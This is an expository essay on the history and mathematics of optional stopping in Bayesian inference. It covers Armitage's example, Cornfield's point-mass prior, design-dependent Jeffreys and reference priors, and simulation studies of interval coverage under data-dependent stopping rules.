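Savage's bound concerned Bayes factors, but Armitage's example has none, because a flat prior gives the exact value θ = 0 zero probability both before and after the data are seen. Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, connected Savage's bound to Armitage's example in 1966.

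Cornfield accepted the stopping rule principle reluctantly. Greenhouse (2012), in *On becoming a Bayesian*, traces the change through Cornfield's letters to Savage. In December 1961 Cornfield, like many of his colleagues, still had difficulty accepting that the stopping rule is irrelevant. In January he wrote that Savage's remarks on the subject "are beginning to take hold".

Part of Cornfield's case was that the frequentist alternative also gives strange results. *The next steps* (Etz, 2016) quotes his example of an experimenter who just misses the 5 per cent level and asks how many more observations he needs. The experimenter admits that he would have published if the first batch had been significant. The correct answer is that no number will do, because he has already run a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a true hypothesis and any further chance to reject takes the total above 5 per cent.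 A planned sequential design avoids this by allowing less than a 5 per cent risk at the first look, but this experimenter had not planned one.

His reply to Armitage's example was about the prior. Anyone who worries about rejecting a true hypothesis must think that it might be true, and should therefore give it some positive probability. With such a lump of prior probability on θ = 0, a result k standard errors from zero no longer means the same thing at every sample size. With a N(0,1) prior on the alternative, the Bayes factor against the null is

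B = (1/√(n+1)) · exp[z²n / 2(n+1)].

For a result exactly on the experimenter's line, at z = 1.96, it takes these values:

| Observations | Bayes factor against the null | Probability of the null, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

After ten observations the result is slight evidence against the null. After 10,000 it favours the null by nearly 15 to 1, although the p-value is 0.05 in both cases. This divergence is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Even at three standard errors, where the p-value is 0.003, the factor after 10,000 observations is 0.90, which barely changes the odds. Cornfield pointed out that the posterior probability of the null approaches one as n grows, however small the lump and however large the fixed k. An experimenter who has to wait a long time for z to cross the line therefore ends up with data that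 support the null he wanted to discredit.

The lump of prior probability at zero also fixes the problem with the interval. With even prior odds, a 95 per cent credible region can exclude zero only if the posterior probability of zero is below 0.05. That requires a Bayes factor above 19 against zero, which happens with probability at most 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, when θ is zero.

Cornfield attributed the certain false rejection to the analyst's giving the true hypothesis zero prior probability, not to ignoring the stopping rule. This is mathematically correct, but it concedes to Armitage that the flat prior is unsafe for anyone who thinks the effect might be exactly zero. Many analysts used that prior, and still do, without asking themselves whether they think so. Stephen Senn, a medical statistician, defends the Bayesian in a comment on Error Statistics. He argues that a lump of prior probability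 on the null pulls every inference towards it, whether or not the experimenter stopped early. Criticising her for making no special adjustment is therefore like calling a driver reckless for not checking the weather before deciding whether to wear a seat belt, when he always wears one. This defence works for a Bayesian whose prior includes the lump, but the prior in Armitage's example does not.

Berger and Wolpert suggest that she might add the lump if she suspects that the experimenter chose the rule because he thinks θ may be zero. If she has no such suspicion and regards zero as no more plausible than its neighbours, they advise her to keep her interval. If the rule required z to exceed 5, the likelihood at zero would be less than 1/250,000 of the likelihood at the average. Yet a frequentist who wants 95 per cent coverage for every θ would usually have to extend the interval to include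 zero when the sample is large. Berger and Wolpert prefer to bet on the values near the average.

At the forum, seven years before Cornfield's paper, David Cox had objected to the lump. He said that after a very large sample with a very small average, either θ is zero or it lies in a narrow band close to zero. A prior that spreads the alternative widely makes that band improbable before the data are seen. In the last row of the table, the N(0,1) prior gives only about 3 per cent to values within 0.04 of zero. If the alternative had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1, the same data would give a factor of 2.1 against the null, rather than the table's 0.07. Good suggested a prior density that rises steeply towards zero. Savage admitted that the priors under discussion did not suit many practical problems, but denied that this was a reason to adopt a procedure that no prior could justify.

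Cox's objection limits what anyone can conclude from a factor of 0.07, but it does not affect the 1/k bound, which holds for any proper prior on the alternative. With Good's steep prior, small effects would be easier to detect, and the experimenter would still have at most a 1 in 20 chance of forcing a factor of 20 against a true null.

Cornfield used the method, under the name "relative betting odds", in the University Group Diabetes Program, a large American trial of diabetes treatments. According to the James Lind Library, this was the first clinical trial to use a Bayesian analysis. Nearly six years after the first patient enrolled, the investigators found more cardiovascular deaths than expected among patients taking the drug tolbutamide. By the eighth year of follow-up, there were 26 such deaths among 204 patients on tolbutamide and 10 among 205 on placebo. Cornfield compared the hypothesis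 of equal risk with that of a 25 per cent higher risk on tolbutamide and obtained odds of 0.15, so anyone's prior odds on equal risk should fall by 85 per cent. The investigators, who also had frequentist analyses, voted in June 1969 to drop the drug. When critics attacked the decision, Cornfield defended it largely with p-values.

### A proper prior without a lump

The trouble with the Bayes factor against a simple null comes from the prior being improper, and any proper prior removes it, but a proper prior does not always remove the trouble with the interval.

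If θ has a N(0,1) prior with no lump at zero, the posterior after n observations has mean nx̄/(n+1) and standard deviation 1/√(n+1). Its 95 per cent interval excludes zero when the sum of the observations is more than 1.96√(n+1) from zero. For large n this is practically the same boundary as before, so if θ is exactly zero, the law of the iterated logarithm still guarantees that the sum will cross it and the experimenter will obtain an interval that excludes the true value.

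Savage said as much at the forum, in a passage that fits poorly with his "surely no". As he understood Armitage's example, the prior was spread broadly around zero and the experimenter was determined to raise tenfold the odds that the mean is positive. Savage said that if the mean is negative, the experimenter succeeds with probability at most a tenth, but this is an average over the negative values in the prior. The experimenter is sure to succeed if the mean is zero, and almost sure to if it is slightly negative. Savage did not think this damaging, because a person with such a prior "felt very sure at the outset" that the mean was not close to zero.

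A proper prior guarantees the interval's coverage in the same averaged sense. If θ is drawn from the prior and the study is run under any stopping rule that is sure to end, the posterior probability that the interval contains θ is 0.95 for each possible record. Averaged over all records, the probability that the interval contains θ is therefore also 0.95. The interval misses θ 5 per cent of the time overall, and Armitage's rule concentrates these misses at values of θ around zero. The values of θ for which the interval misses more than half the time can have at most 10 per cent of the prior probability, because otherwise the overall miss rate would exceed 5 per cent.

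How reassuring this is depends on where the true values come from. Suppose a laboratory tests many treatments, of which 20 per cent have exactly no effect and the rest have effects that follow the N(0,1) prior. If the experimenter follows the open-ended rule and the analyst uses the N(0,1) prior for every treatment, her intervals have 95 per cent coverage for the treatments with real effects and none for the others. Her overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. With a fixed sample size it would have stayed close to 95 per cent. Her prior is slightly wrong under either design, but the open-ended rule makes the effect on coverage much larger.

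Savage allowed in his forum lecture that a uniform distribution over the whole line could make sense as a finitely additive measure, and he did not reject flat priors for being improper. He ended his answer to Armitage by saying that no example yet pointed strongly to a role for optional stopping when prior probabilities are vague, although Armitage had just given one.

### Giordano's explanation of the unchanged posterior

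In *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, Giordano (2026) examines why the same stopping rule leaves the posterior unchanged under a proper normal prior, comparing the rule with a form of selective reporting. Suppose a researcher publishes only datasets whose average lies between 19.99 and 20.01. Publication is likely if θ is near 20 and almost impossible if θ is zero, so a reader has to divide the likelihood by the probability of publication, and a published average of 20 then carries little information. Under Armitage's rule, by contrast, the study is sure to reach the line eventually for every value of θ. Giordano calls the event "stopping occurs" ancillary, meaning that its probability does not depend on θ. The reader therefore learns nothing about θ from the fact that the study stopped, and dividing the likelihood by the probability of stopping, which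 is one, leaves it unchanged.

This is right about Armitage's rule, but in general the posterior can be unaffected by the stopping rule even when stopping is not certain. Suppose the experimenter uses a one-sided rule and stops only when the average is 1.96 standard errors above zero. He is sure to stop if θ is 1 and will almost certainly never stop if θ is −1, so stopping is strongly informative about θ. But if he stops at the fiftieth observation with an average of 0.28, the usual cancellation applies, and the posterior is the same as under a fixed sample of fifty. Giordano suggests restricting the stopping rule principle to rules that are sure to stop, which is a stronger condition than the argument needs when the analyst knows that only one study began.

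Giordano's model of the stopping rule also has a gap. He draws a sample size N at random, independently of the data, and keeps the dataset only if it first crosses the line at exactly N. He treats this as equivalent to sampling until the data cross, but a dataset can fail this test because N was too small or too large, and the chance of that depends on θ. Suppose N is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If θ is 5, nearly every run crosses at the first observation, so the researcher keeps about half the datasets. If θ is zero, he keeps about 4 per cent. Readers of the surviving datasets would have to correct for this, as in the example of averages near 20. An experimenter who stops when the data cross discards nothing, so his readers have nothing to correct. Giordano's conclusion about the posterior therefore stands, but it follows from the ordinary cancellation, not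 from his comparison with discarded samples.

His remarks on scale are more useful. The line stays 1.96 standard errors from zero, but the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the line approaches zero in units of θ. The rule makes the experimenter collect more data when θ is near zero, which could even be sensible for someone who needs precise estimates there. If θ is zero and the crossing comes at the 10,000th observation, the flat-prior interval runs from just above zero to about 0.04. It excludes the true value, but it is accurate enough about the size of the effect for most practical purposes. Early crossings produce larger errors. When θ is zero, 14 per cent of studies stop within the first five observations, and each reports an average at least 0.88 standard deviations from the truth.

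## Objective priors that change with the stopping rule, 1946–2008

The analyst in Armitage's example used the same flat prior whatever the stopping rule. Some objective Bayesians would have changed her prior along with the rule, because they derive priors from a formula that includes the expected number of observations. Harold Jeffreys published the formula in 1946, and from the 1960s other statisticians worked out what it implies for stopping rules.

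### Jeffreys' rule

A flat prior depends on how the analyst describes the unknown quantity. Suppose two people say they know nothing about θ, a coin's chance of heads. One adopts a flat prior for θ, which gives probability 0.5 to θ being below one half. The other adopts a flat prior for θ², the chance of two heads in a row, which gives the same event probability 0.25.

Jeffreys' rule removes this disagreement. It sets

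p(θ) ∝ √I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information, the average of minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood when θ is the true value. Fisher information measures how precisely the experiment tends to locate θ. In large samples 1/√I(θ) is the standard error of the best estimate, so the rule puts the most density on values that the experiment would estimate most precisely. Changing from θ to θ² stretches the standard error and the scale by the same factor, so the two people now agree.

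The average in this definition runs over every result the experiment could have produced, and that is how the stopping rule enters. For independent observations, Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, write the information in the whole experiment as

I(θ) = E(N | θ) · I₁(θ),

where N is the number of observations and I₁ is the information in one of them. With a single unknown parameter, the prior is therefore the fixed-sample prior multiplied by the square root of the expected sample size. If the sample size is fixed, that factor is the same for every θ and cancels. If the rule depends on the data, the expected sample size usually varies with θ, and the prior changes shape. Sun and Berger credit the idea to David Bartholomew and Seymour Geisser.

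### The coin again

The log-likelihood of one flip is ln θ for a head and ln(1−θ) for a tail. Minus the second derivatives are 1/θ² and 1/(1−θ)². Weighting these by the probabilities θ and 1−θ gives 1/θ + 1/(1−θ), so

I₁(θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)].

If the experiment stops after ten flips, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1/2), which is proper. If it stops at the third tail, the expected number of flips is 3/(1−θ), because each tail takes 1/(1−θ) flips on average. The prior is then proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1), which is improper because its integral diverges near θ = 1. The posterior is still proper because the data always contain three tails.

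With 7 heads and 3 tails, the two plans give these results. The probabilities in the last row come from Wolpert.

| | Ten flips | Until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(7.5, 3.5) | Beta(7.5, 3) |
| Posterior mean | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Probability that θ is one half or less | 0.102 | 0.070 |

Under the uniform prior, the last figure was 0.113 for both plans. Under Jeffreys' rule, the two people again disagree at a 10 per cent threshold, in the same direction as their p-values.

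The third-tail prior gives more weight to high values of θ because the experiment runs longer when the coin favours heads. A coin with θ = 0.9 needs 30 flips on average to produce three tails, while a fair coin needs six, so the experiment estimates θ more precisely when it is near 0.9. The density at θ = 0.9 is about 3.7 times the density at θ = 0.5 under the third-tail prior, compared with 1.7 times under the ten-flip prior.

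The two posteriors differ by only half a tail, which matters when there are only three tails. With 700 heads and 300 tails, the posterior means would be 0.6998 and 0.7001, and the difference between them would be much smaller than the likely error in either.

### Reference priors and coverage

Jeffreys did not trust his general rule for problems with several unknown parameters. For normal observations with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the rule gives a prior of 1/σ², but he preferred 1/σ. According to Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), he objected that the general rule does not account for the number of means estimated from the same data.

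In 1979 José Bernardo proposed a more general method for constructing what he called reference priors. It selects the prior that the data would, on average, change the most if the experiment were repeated many times. In regular problems with one parameter, it gives the same prior as Jeffreys' rule, as Berger, Bernardo and Sun note. With several parameters, the analyst ranks them by importance and builds the prior in stages. Keying Ye extended the method in 1993 to sequential experiments whose expected length depends only on the parameter of interest, and Sun and Berger relaxed that condition.

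In one of their examples, both the mean and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution are unknown. The researcher samples until the number of observations exceeds a chosen multiple of the estimated σ, which is sensible if observations are costly and noisier data require more of them. The expected sample size is then roughly proportional to σ, so the reference prior is multiplied by √σ and changes from 1/σ to 1/√σ. This gives more weight to large values of σ and widens the interval for the mean. After ten observations with a sample standard deviation of one, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.74 on either side of the sample mean instead of 0.72.

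The extra width compensates for a bias in the rule, which tends to stop sampling when the sample understates σ. Sun and Berger show that as the chosen multiple grows, the gap between posterior probability and coverage under the 1/√σ prior shrinks at least as fast as one over the multiple, which no other prior achieves.

The effect is larger in their coverage figures for the coin. Suppose θ is 0.9, the experimenter stops at the second tail, and the analyst reports an upper bound that θ has a 5 per cent posterior probability of exceeding. With the fixed-sample prior, the bound is too low whenever the second tail arrives within six flips, which happens in 11.4 per cent of repetitions. With the sequential prior, it is too low only when the second tail arrives within four flips, which happens in 5.2 per cent. If the experimenter waits for the thirtieth tail, the failure rates are 6.2 per cent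 with the fixed-sample prior and 5.1 per cent with the sequential prior. The sequential prior does not keep the failure rate near 5 per cent in every case. If the coin is fair and the flips stop at the second tail, the bound almost never fails under either prior, because short experiments have few possible results.

Sun and Berger also treat a running total that drifts at an unknown rate θ until it hits a fixed barrier above or below zero. Their prior for θ is proportional to 1/√|θ|. It falls as the drift gets stronger because a strong drift ends the experiment quickly. Under Armitage's rule the average sample size is infinite at θ = 0, so the same formula gives a prior density that rises without limit as θ approaches zero, much like the steep prior that Good suggested at the forum. If a long run stops at z = 1.96, the posterior probability that θ is negative is about a quarter under this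 prior, compared with 0.025 under the flat prior. The 95 per cent interval includes zero, so Armitage's experimenter has failed to exclude it.

This answers Armitage's objection without Cornfield's lump of prior probability, but the analyst now has to know the stopping rule, which was Armitage's main point. The same observations from a planned sample would still get the flat prior and an interval that excludes zero.

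### The charge against design-dependent priors

Subjective Bayesians object that these priors breach the likelihood principle. *The likelihood principle and reference priors*, a section of the textbook *Bayesian Statistics*, states that priors from Jeffreys' rule depend on which experiment the researcher means to perform, and therefore "on intentions".

Kass and Wasserman add that the conclusion can depend on the order in which the data arrive. Suppose someone flips the coin ten times, gets 7 heads and 3 tails, and then flips until the next tail, which takes three more flips. If she starts from the ten-flip prior and updates on all thirteen flips, her posterior is Beta(9.5, 4.5), with a mean of 0.679. If she had done the shorter experiment first and used its prior, the same results would have given Beta(9.5, 4), with a mean of 0.704. The order makes no difference under any fixed prior.

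She can avoid the conflict by deriving a single prior for both experiments together, since their expected sample sizes add. But this works only if she planned both from the start. If she decided to continue only after seeing the ten flips, she would have to revise a prior that was supposed to be set before she saw any data.

Some experiments have no plan from which to derive a prior. Wolpert says that most researchers begin without a clear idea of when they will stop. Edwards, Lindman and Savage's experimenter, who collects data until his money or patience runs out, could not say what his expected sample size would be if θ were 0.9. Even when the stopping rule is explicit, the expected sample size may have no formula. Sun and Berger's most direct method then estimates it by simulating the experiment, perhaps thousands of times, for each value of θ the computer tries. Their faster approximation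 needs only one simulated experiment per value.

### Priors as conventions

Objective Bayesians can accept violating the likelihood principle because they do not claim that their priors describe anyone's opinion. Jeffreys moved towards this view. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability given the data, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By the 1950s, as Kass and Wasserman document, he thought scientists could settle on priors by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He answered "but who needs a definition?" when Savage said that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

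*Reference Analysis*, by Bernardo, likewise describes reference priors as "standards for scientific communication" rather than personal beliefs. A reference posterior is meant to show what the data imply when the prior contributes as little as possible. How much a prior contributes depends on how much information the experiment can be expected to provide, so on this account the prior naturally depends on the design. James Berger evidently found this position tolerable, since he wrote a book with Wolpert defending the likelihood principle and later worked out, with Sun, the priors that depart from it.

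But a convention could also ignore the stopping rule. Statisticians could agree to use the ten-flip prior for every coin experiment, since it is the same as the prior for a single flip. They would then respect the stopping rule principle and get the same answer in whatever order they processed the data. Their coverage would be less accurate, as with the bound that should fail 5 per cent of the time but fails 11.4 per cent of the time. Objective Bayesians who insist on the sequential prior are therefore giving up the likelihood principle largely for accuracy over repeated experiments, which is a frequentist aim. Not all objective Bayesians use such accuracy to justify their priors. Kass and Wasserman report that Jeffreys noted when his methods agreed with frequentist ones but did not defend his priors on that ground, whereas Berger and Bernardo have used coverage to choose between priors.

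Subjective Bayesians have a problem here too. With the uniform prior, the upper bound for the coin with θ = 0.9, stopped at the second tail, falls below θ 15 per cent of the time. The usual reply is that the failure rate averages 5 per cent over the prior, but this helps only someone who really holds that prior.

### Is the design itself evidence?

Rodolfo de Cristofaro argued in *L'influence du plan d'échantillonnage dans l'inférence statistique* (1996) and *On the foundations of likelihood principle* (2004) that a prior should not ignore the design, because the analyst knows the design before seeing any data and it is therefore legitimate prior information. Bunouf and Lecoutre agree in *Bayesian priors in sequential binomial design* (2006) and conclude that the prior must incorporate the stopping rule. Bayes' theorem allows the prior to depend on the design, and a subjective Bayesian already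 takes the design into account when she suspects that it was chosen after an unreported pilot study. The dispute is over whether the prior should also change when the choice of design had nothing to do with the coin.

Suppose a laboratory tosses a separate, fair coin to choose between ten flips and flipping until the third tail. Each plan is equally likely whatever θ is, so learning which was chosen gives no reason to change any probability for θ. Jeffreys' rule nevertheless gives a different prior for each plan. The prior for the third-tail plan favours heads more, but that difference cannot be evidence in the ordinary sense.

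This is also the mixture from Birnbaum's proof, and an objective Bayesian must reject one of his premises, depending on how she chooses her prior. If she uses the prior for whichever plan the toss selected, the two results in the mixture lead to different posteriors, although sufficiency requires treating them as the same evidence. If she instead derives one prior for the whole procedure, including the toss, 7 heads and 3 tails would give a posterior mean of about 0.70 under either plan. But the same ten flips would have given 0.682 if the laboratory had never considered the other plan, which violates Birnbaum's conditionality principle.

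De Cristofaro could answer that the prior depends on the design because of a rule for assigning probabilities, not because the design is a clue about the coin. He proposed such a rule in *A new formulation of the principle of indifference* (2008), which revises the old principle that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. He held that his version avoids the paradoxes of earlier ones and that probabilities can therefore be objective. But the case for a design-dependent prior then rests on the new principle. Knowing the design in advance allows the analyst to use it in the prior but doesn't give her a reason to.

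Bunouf and Lecoutre's results suggest a different reason for the correction. They extend Jeffreys' prior to a wide class of stopping rules for coin-like trials, and find that the resulting change in the posterior is proportional to the bias that the stopping rule causes in the usual estimate. When a coin is flipped until the third tail, the record always ends in a tail, so the share of heads, here 7/10, is too low on average. The unbiased estimate is 7/9, and the sequential prior raises the posterior mean from 0.682 to 0.714. In *On Bayesian estimators in multistage binomial designs* (2008), they use such priors to construct estimates for trials that proceed in stages, and judge them by their frequentist properties. Savage and Bartlett had agreed at the forum that unbiasedness is unimportant, and anyone who shares that view has little reason to want the correction.

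Pragmatic Bayesians sometimes let the design influence a prior for more modest reasons. *Why won't you cheat with me?* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog, defends scaling a prior by fixed information about the experiment, after a commenter objected to the practice. Good's remark at the forum about simplified priors supports a similar practice. An analyst may need to think harder about her opinions before a very large experiment, but she does not have to change them because of it.

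## Rosenbaum and Rubin's test of a flat prior against a different truth, 1984

Armitage's example fixed the true mean at exactly zero, a value that someone with a broad prior thinks very unlikely. In 1984 the American statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin tested the flat prior in a less extreme setting, where the true mean varies from study to study and is never exactly zero. They reported in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* that a wrong prior does more harm if the data determine when to stop.

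### When the prior is right

The averaged guarantee for a Bayesian with a proper prior holds when the true values come from that prior. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, take the argument from Rubin. Let D be the complete record of a study, including its stopping point, and let I(D) be the 95 per cent interval the analyst reports.

The overall coverage is

P(θ in I(D)) = Σ P(D) · P(θ in I(D) | D) = Σ P(D) · 0.95 = 0.95.

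The stopping rule affects only P(D), the frequency of each record. These frequencies are the weights in the average, so changing them makes no difference when every number being averaged is 0.95.

Those numbers are all 0.95 only because the analyst's posterior is also the distribution of true values among the studies that end with D. With a mismatched prior, the two distributions differ, and the probability that the interval contains θ is above 0.95 for some records and below it for others. A stopping rule that produces more of the records below 0.95 lowers the average probability.

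### A flat prior and normal truths

Rosenbaum and Rubin drew the true means from a normal distribution with precision ρ, the inverse of its variance, so the means were closer together when ρ was larger. The analyst used a flat prior and reported 95 per cent intervals. Rubin explains in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014) that the simulations compared the right and wrong priors by measuring how much of the right posterior's probability lay within the wrong prior's interval. This probability is 0.95 for every record when the prior is matched, but it varied with the flat prior. It was further from 0.95 under data-dependent stopping rules than under fixed ones, and the difference grew with ρ.

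Overall coverage does not reveal the problem when the sample size is fixed. The interval x̄ ± 1.96/√n contains θ in 95 per cent of repetitions whatever θ is, and so in 95 per cent of studies whatever prior generated θ. The records with too much coverage exactly balance those with too little.

The formulas show which records have too little. Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of one and the true means are centred on zero. Someone who knew the generating prior would have the posterior

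θ ~ N(n·x̄/(n+ρ), 1/(n+ρ)),

where the second term is the variance. The generating prior has the same effect as ρ extra observations averaging zero, so it pulls the estimate towards zero. The flat-prior interval is centred on x̄ instead, which is off-centre by

x̄ − n·x̄/(n+ρ) = ρ·x̄/(n+ρ).

The flat-prior interval is also wider than the correct interval. When the average is near zero, the extra width more than offsets the small error in the centre, and coverage exceeds 95 per cent. When a small sample gives a large average, the error in the centre is too big for the extra width to offset, and coverage falls below 95 per cent. An experimenter who stops as soon as the result is significant will stop early on exactly this kind of data.

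When z = 1.96, the interval just touches zero. After one observation, it contains θ with probability 0.92 if ρ is 1 and 0.72 if ρ is 10. After 100 observations, the probability is 0.96 even if ρ is 10. With one observation and ρ = 10, the observed value is 1.96 and the interval runs from zero to 3.92, but the correct posterior has a mean of only 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The analyst gives θ a 2.5 per cent chance of being negative, when the correct figure is 28 per cent. After 100 observations, the same z comes from an average of 0.196, so the flat-prior estimate is close to the correct posterior mean, which is again 0.18.

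Many studies have z well beyond 1.96, and their intervals cover the true value less often. The next table gives the coverage of the flat-prior interval when ρ is 10, separately for studies with z beyond 1.96 in either direction and for the rest.

| Fixed sample size | Share of studies beyond 1.96 | Coverage among them | Coverage among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 36% | 99% |
| 10 | 17% | 81% | 98% |
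| 100 | 55% | 94% | 96% |

Coverage in each row averages 95 per cent. If an experimenter stops after the first observation when z is beyond 1.96, and otherwise continues to 100 observations, overall coverage falls to about 91 per cent, although fixing either sample size in advance would have given 95. The 6 per cent of studies that stop early have intervals with very poor coverage. The rest would have had very good coverage after one observation, but continuing to the larger sample gives them only ordinary coverage.

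The coverage at a given z depends on ρ and n only through ρ/n, so an experimenter can avoid most of the loss of coverage by waiting until n is many times ρ before first looking at the data. He needs only a rough idea of how widely the true effects vary, not their exact distribution.

### More looks, and priors that are too narrow

Zhou and Ji's simulations show how the error grows with the number of looks. The simulated drug trials enrol up to 1,000 patients and stop as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.95. The true effects, measured in standard deviations of the patients' outcomes, follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The near-flat prior in the table is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Each figure is the percentage of 95 per cent intervals that contained the true effect in 10,000 simulated trials.

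| Number of looks | Near-flat prior, true effects with SD 1 | Near-flat prior, true effects with SD 0.5 | Near-flat prior, true effects with SD 0.1 | Matched prior, true effects with SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 88.1 | 95.3 |

With the matched prior, coverage differs from 95 per cent by no more than chance would explain. With the near-flat prior and small true effects, coverage falls by more than six percentage points between one look and 1,000 looks. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a ρ of 100. Coverage falls least when the effects vary most, as Rosenbaum and Rubin found.

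A prior that is too narrow can be much worse. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the analysis prior's was 0.1, Zhou and Ji found coverage of 47 per cent with a single look and 34 per cent with 1,000. Unlike the flat prior, the narrow prior pulls estimates too far toward zero. Suppose a drug's true effect is 1 and the patients' results average exactly that. With a look after every patient, the trial stops at the eighteenth, when the prior still counts as much as 100 patients with no benefit. The conclusion that the drug works is correct, but the reported interval, −0.03 to 0.33, is far below the true effect. After 1,000 patients, the data would have largely outweighed the prior.

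A mismatch need not do much harm by itself. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) concerns studies whose data cannot fully determine the quantity of interest, however much is collected. It calls coverage over a series of different studies "labwise". In its example on silica dust and lung cancer, coverage was 94.8 per cent when the generating prior matched the analysis prior. Eight alterations to the generating prior, such as moving one of its means by a standard deviation, made no important difference. The example did not involve optional stopping, so it is consistent with Rosenbaum and Rubin's claim that the wrong prior and the stopping rule cause harm in combination.

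In the interview, Rubin says that Bayesian inference works in principle but needs the right model, which nobody has in practice. Analysts therefore need another way to find out how wrong their conclusions could be. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that they should do this by calculating how a Bayesian method performs over repeated use. He did not conclude that the stopping rule should enter Bayes' theorem.

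Those calculations require a range of true values to average over. In an interview with Li and Mealli, Rubin recalls a conversation with Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals and defined them as procedures with the right coverage under every possible prior, including priors that put all their probability on a single point, such as θ = 0. Neyman told him that this requirement was part of the mathematics, and that a working scientist need only care about the priors for the problems he will actually face. On that view, Armitage's example matters more in a field where many effects are exactly zero than in one where few are.

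### Models that cannot generate data

The averaging argument for a matched prior does not apply to a flat prior on the whole line, because nobody can draw a true value from such a prior. Every simulation of a flat-prior analysis must therefore take its true values from somewhere else, so it tests a mismatched prior.

Gelman proposes a name for this in a blog post, *Don’t say “improper prior.” Say “non-generative model.”* A generative model can produce a dataset from scratch by drawing θ and then the observations. A normal model with a N(0,10) prior can do this, but the same model with a flat prior cannot. The model also fails to be generative if the analyst centres the prior on the average of her own data, since she would need the data to draw θ and θ to draw the data. That prior integrates to one, so the usual definition of "improper" does not cover it.

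Gelman adds that a fully generative model needs a distribution for the sample size n. A commenter objected that n is not random if he has decided to stop at 400. Gelman replied that n can still vary across the problems to which people apply the model. This dispute matters less under a data-dependent stopping rule, because the rule and the observations together determine n. A simulation of optional stopping then needs only a way to draw θ, which a flat prior cannot provide.

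Another commenter pointed to work by Peter McCullagh and Han Han, who in 2011 interpreted an improper prior as generating a random scatter of points over the parameter space. With a flat prior on the line, the scatter contains infinitely many points, so it does not yield the single true value that a simulated study needs.

Coverage fell in Zhou and Ji's trials even though the near-flat prior was proper, so impropriety is not the cause. The flat prior also does little harm when the true effects vary widely. Savage's defence of flat priors as approximations holds in such cases, but not when the true effects are small compared with the error in the early data.

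### Gelman on time trends, checks and decisions

In *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, Gelman says a Bayesian can legitimately keep collecting data until there is a result, with two qualifications. First, the analyst can ignore the stopping rule only if her model includes time. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 0.5 standard deviations in the first 50 patients and does nothing for later ones, perhaps because the early patients were sicker. A trial of 200 patients would find an average benefit of about 0.125 standard deviations, and a plot of the results over time would show the decline. A trial that stops when z reaches 1.96 would probably end within the first 50 patients, around the sixteenth if the results run close to their average, so its data would not show that the benefit fades.

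This point concerns robustness, and the stopping rule still cancels. The mistake is assuming a constant effect, and including the stopping rule in the likelihood would not correct it. As with the flat prior, stopping early makes a wrong assumption more harmful because it leaves less data to correct it. Gelman thinks some loss of robustness is worth accepting. He was answering a reader who asked about the early trial of the AIDS drug AZT, which investigators stopped after nineteen deaths on placebo and one on the drug.

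His second qualification is that model checks, unlike inferences within a model, depend on the stopping rule. If θ were zero, a z just above 1.96 would be mildly surprising with a fixed sample size. It would not be surprising if the experimenter was always going to continue until z passed 1.96, so the check has to reproduce the experimenter's rule.

Gelman attributes the remaining trouble to combining Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decision rules, such as acting whenever a 95 per cent interval excludes zero. A commenter compared optional stopping to a referee ending a basketball game as soon as his favourite team takes the lead. Gelman answered that a study, unlike a game, has to produce an inference rather than a winner, and that 8 successes in 20 against 7 in 20 is hardly any evidence that one drug is better. He added that a contest can be unfair without data-dependent stopping. If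 one player gets a single shot from thirty feet, another gets a thousand, and the better success rate wins, the second player will almost certainly win.

Another commenter, Cedric, tried to show that a threshold can be a proper Bayesian decision rule. Suppose that giving a treatment is worth 5 if its effect is positive and −95 if it is negative, and that withholding it is worth 0. If P is the probability of a positive effect, treating has an expected value of

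5P − 95(1 − P) = 100P − 95,

which is above zero exactly when P is above 0.95. Gelman replied that no sensible measure of lives or money would count every harmful effect as equally bad, however small. That is a fair complaint about most medical decisions, but Cedric's construction does answer the claim that such thresholds correspond to no utility function.

A proper decision rule does not correct a mismatched prior either. After one observation at z = 1.96 with ρ = 10, the flat-prior analyst puts P at 0.975 and expects to gain 2.5 by treating. The correct P is 0.72, and treating loses nearly 23 on average. The prior's error does less harm under a utility proportional to the size of the effect, which is closer to what Gelman had in mind. The flat prior gives an effect of 1.96 instead of 0.18, eleven times too large, but gets its direction right, so the analyst decides wrongly only if the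 treatment's cost lies between those two figures.

### Fixing the effect or drawing it, 2018

When Gelman linked to his post again in 2018, the commenters argued over how to test a Bayesian method by simulation. One of them, Stephen, had simulated studies of an effect fixed at zero and found that optional stopping could make a wrong conclusion more than fifteen times as likely. Carlos Ungil replied that a researcher does not know the effect is zero, and that the bias should disappear if Stephen drew a new effect from the prior for each study. Stephen refused, saying that he had set the effect to zero himself and that a hypothesis that is randomly true or false from one run to the next was a "Schrodinger's hypothesis" with no counterpart in real research.

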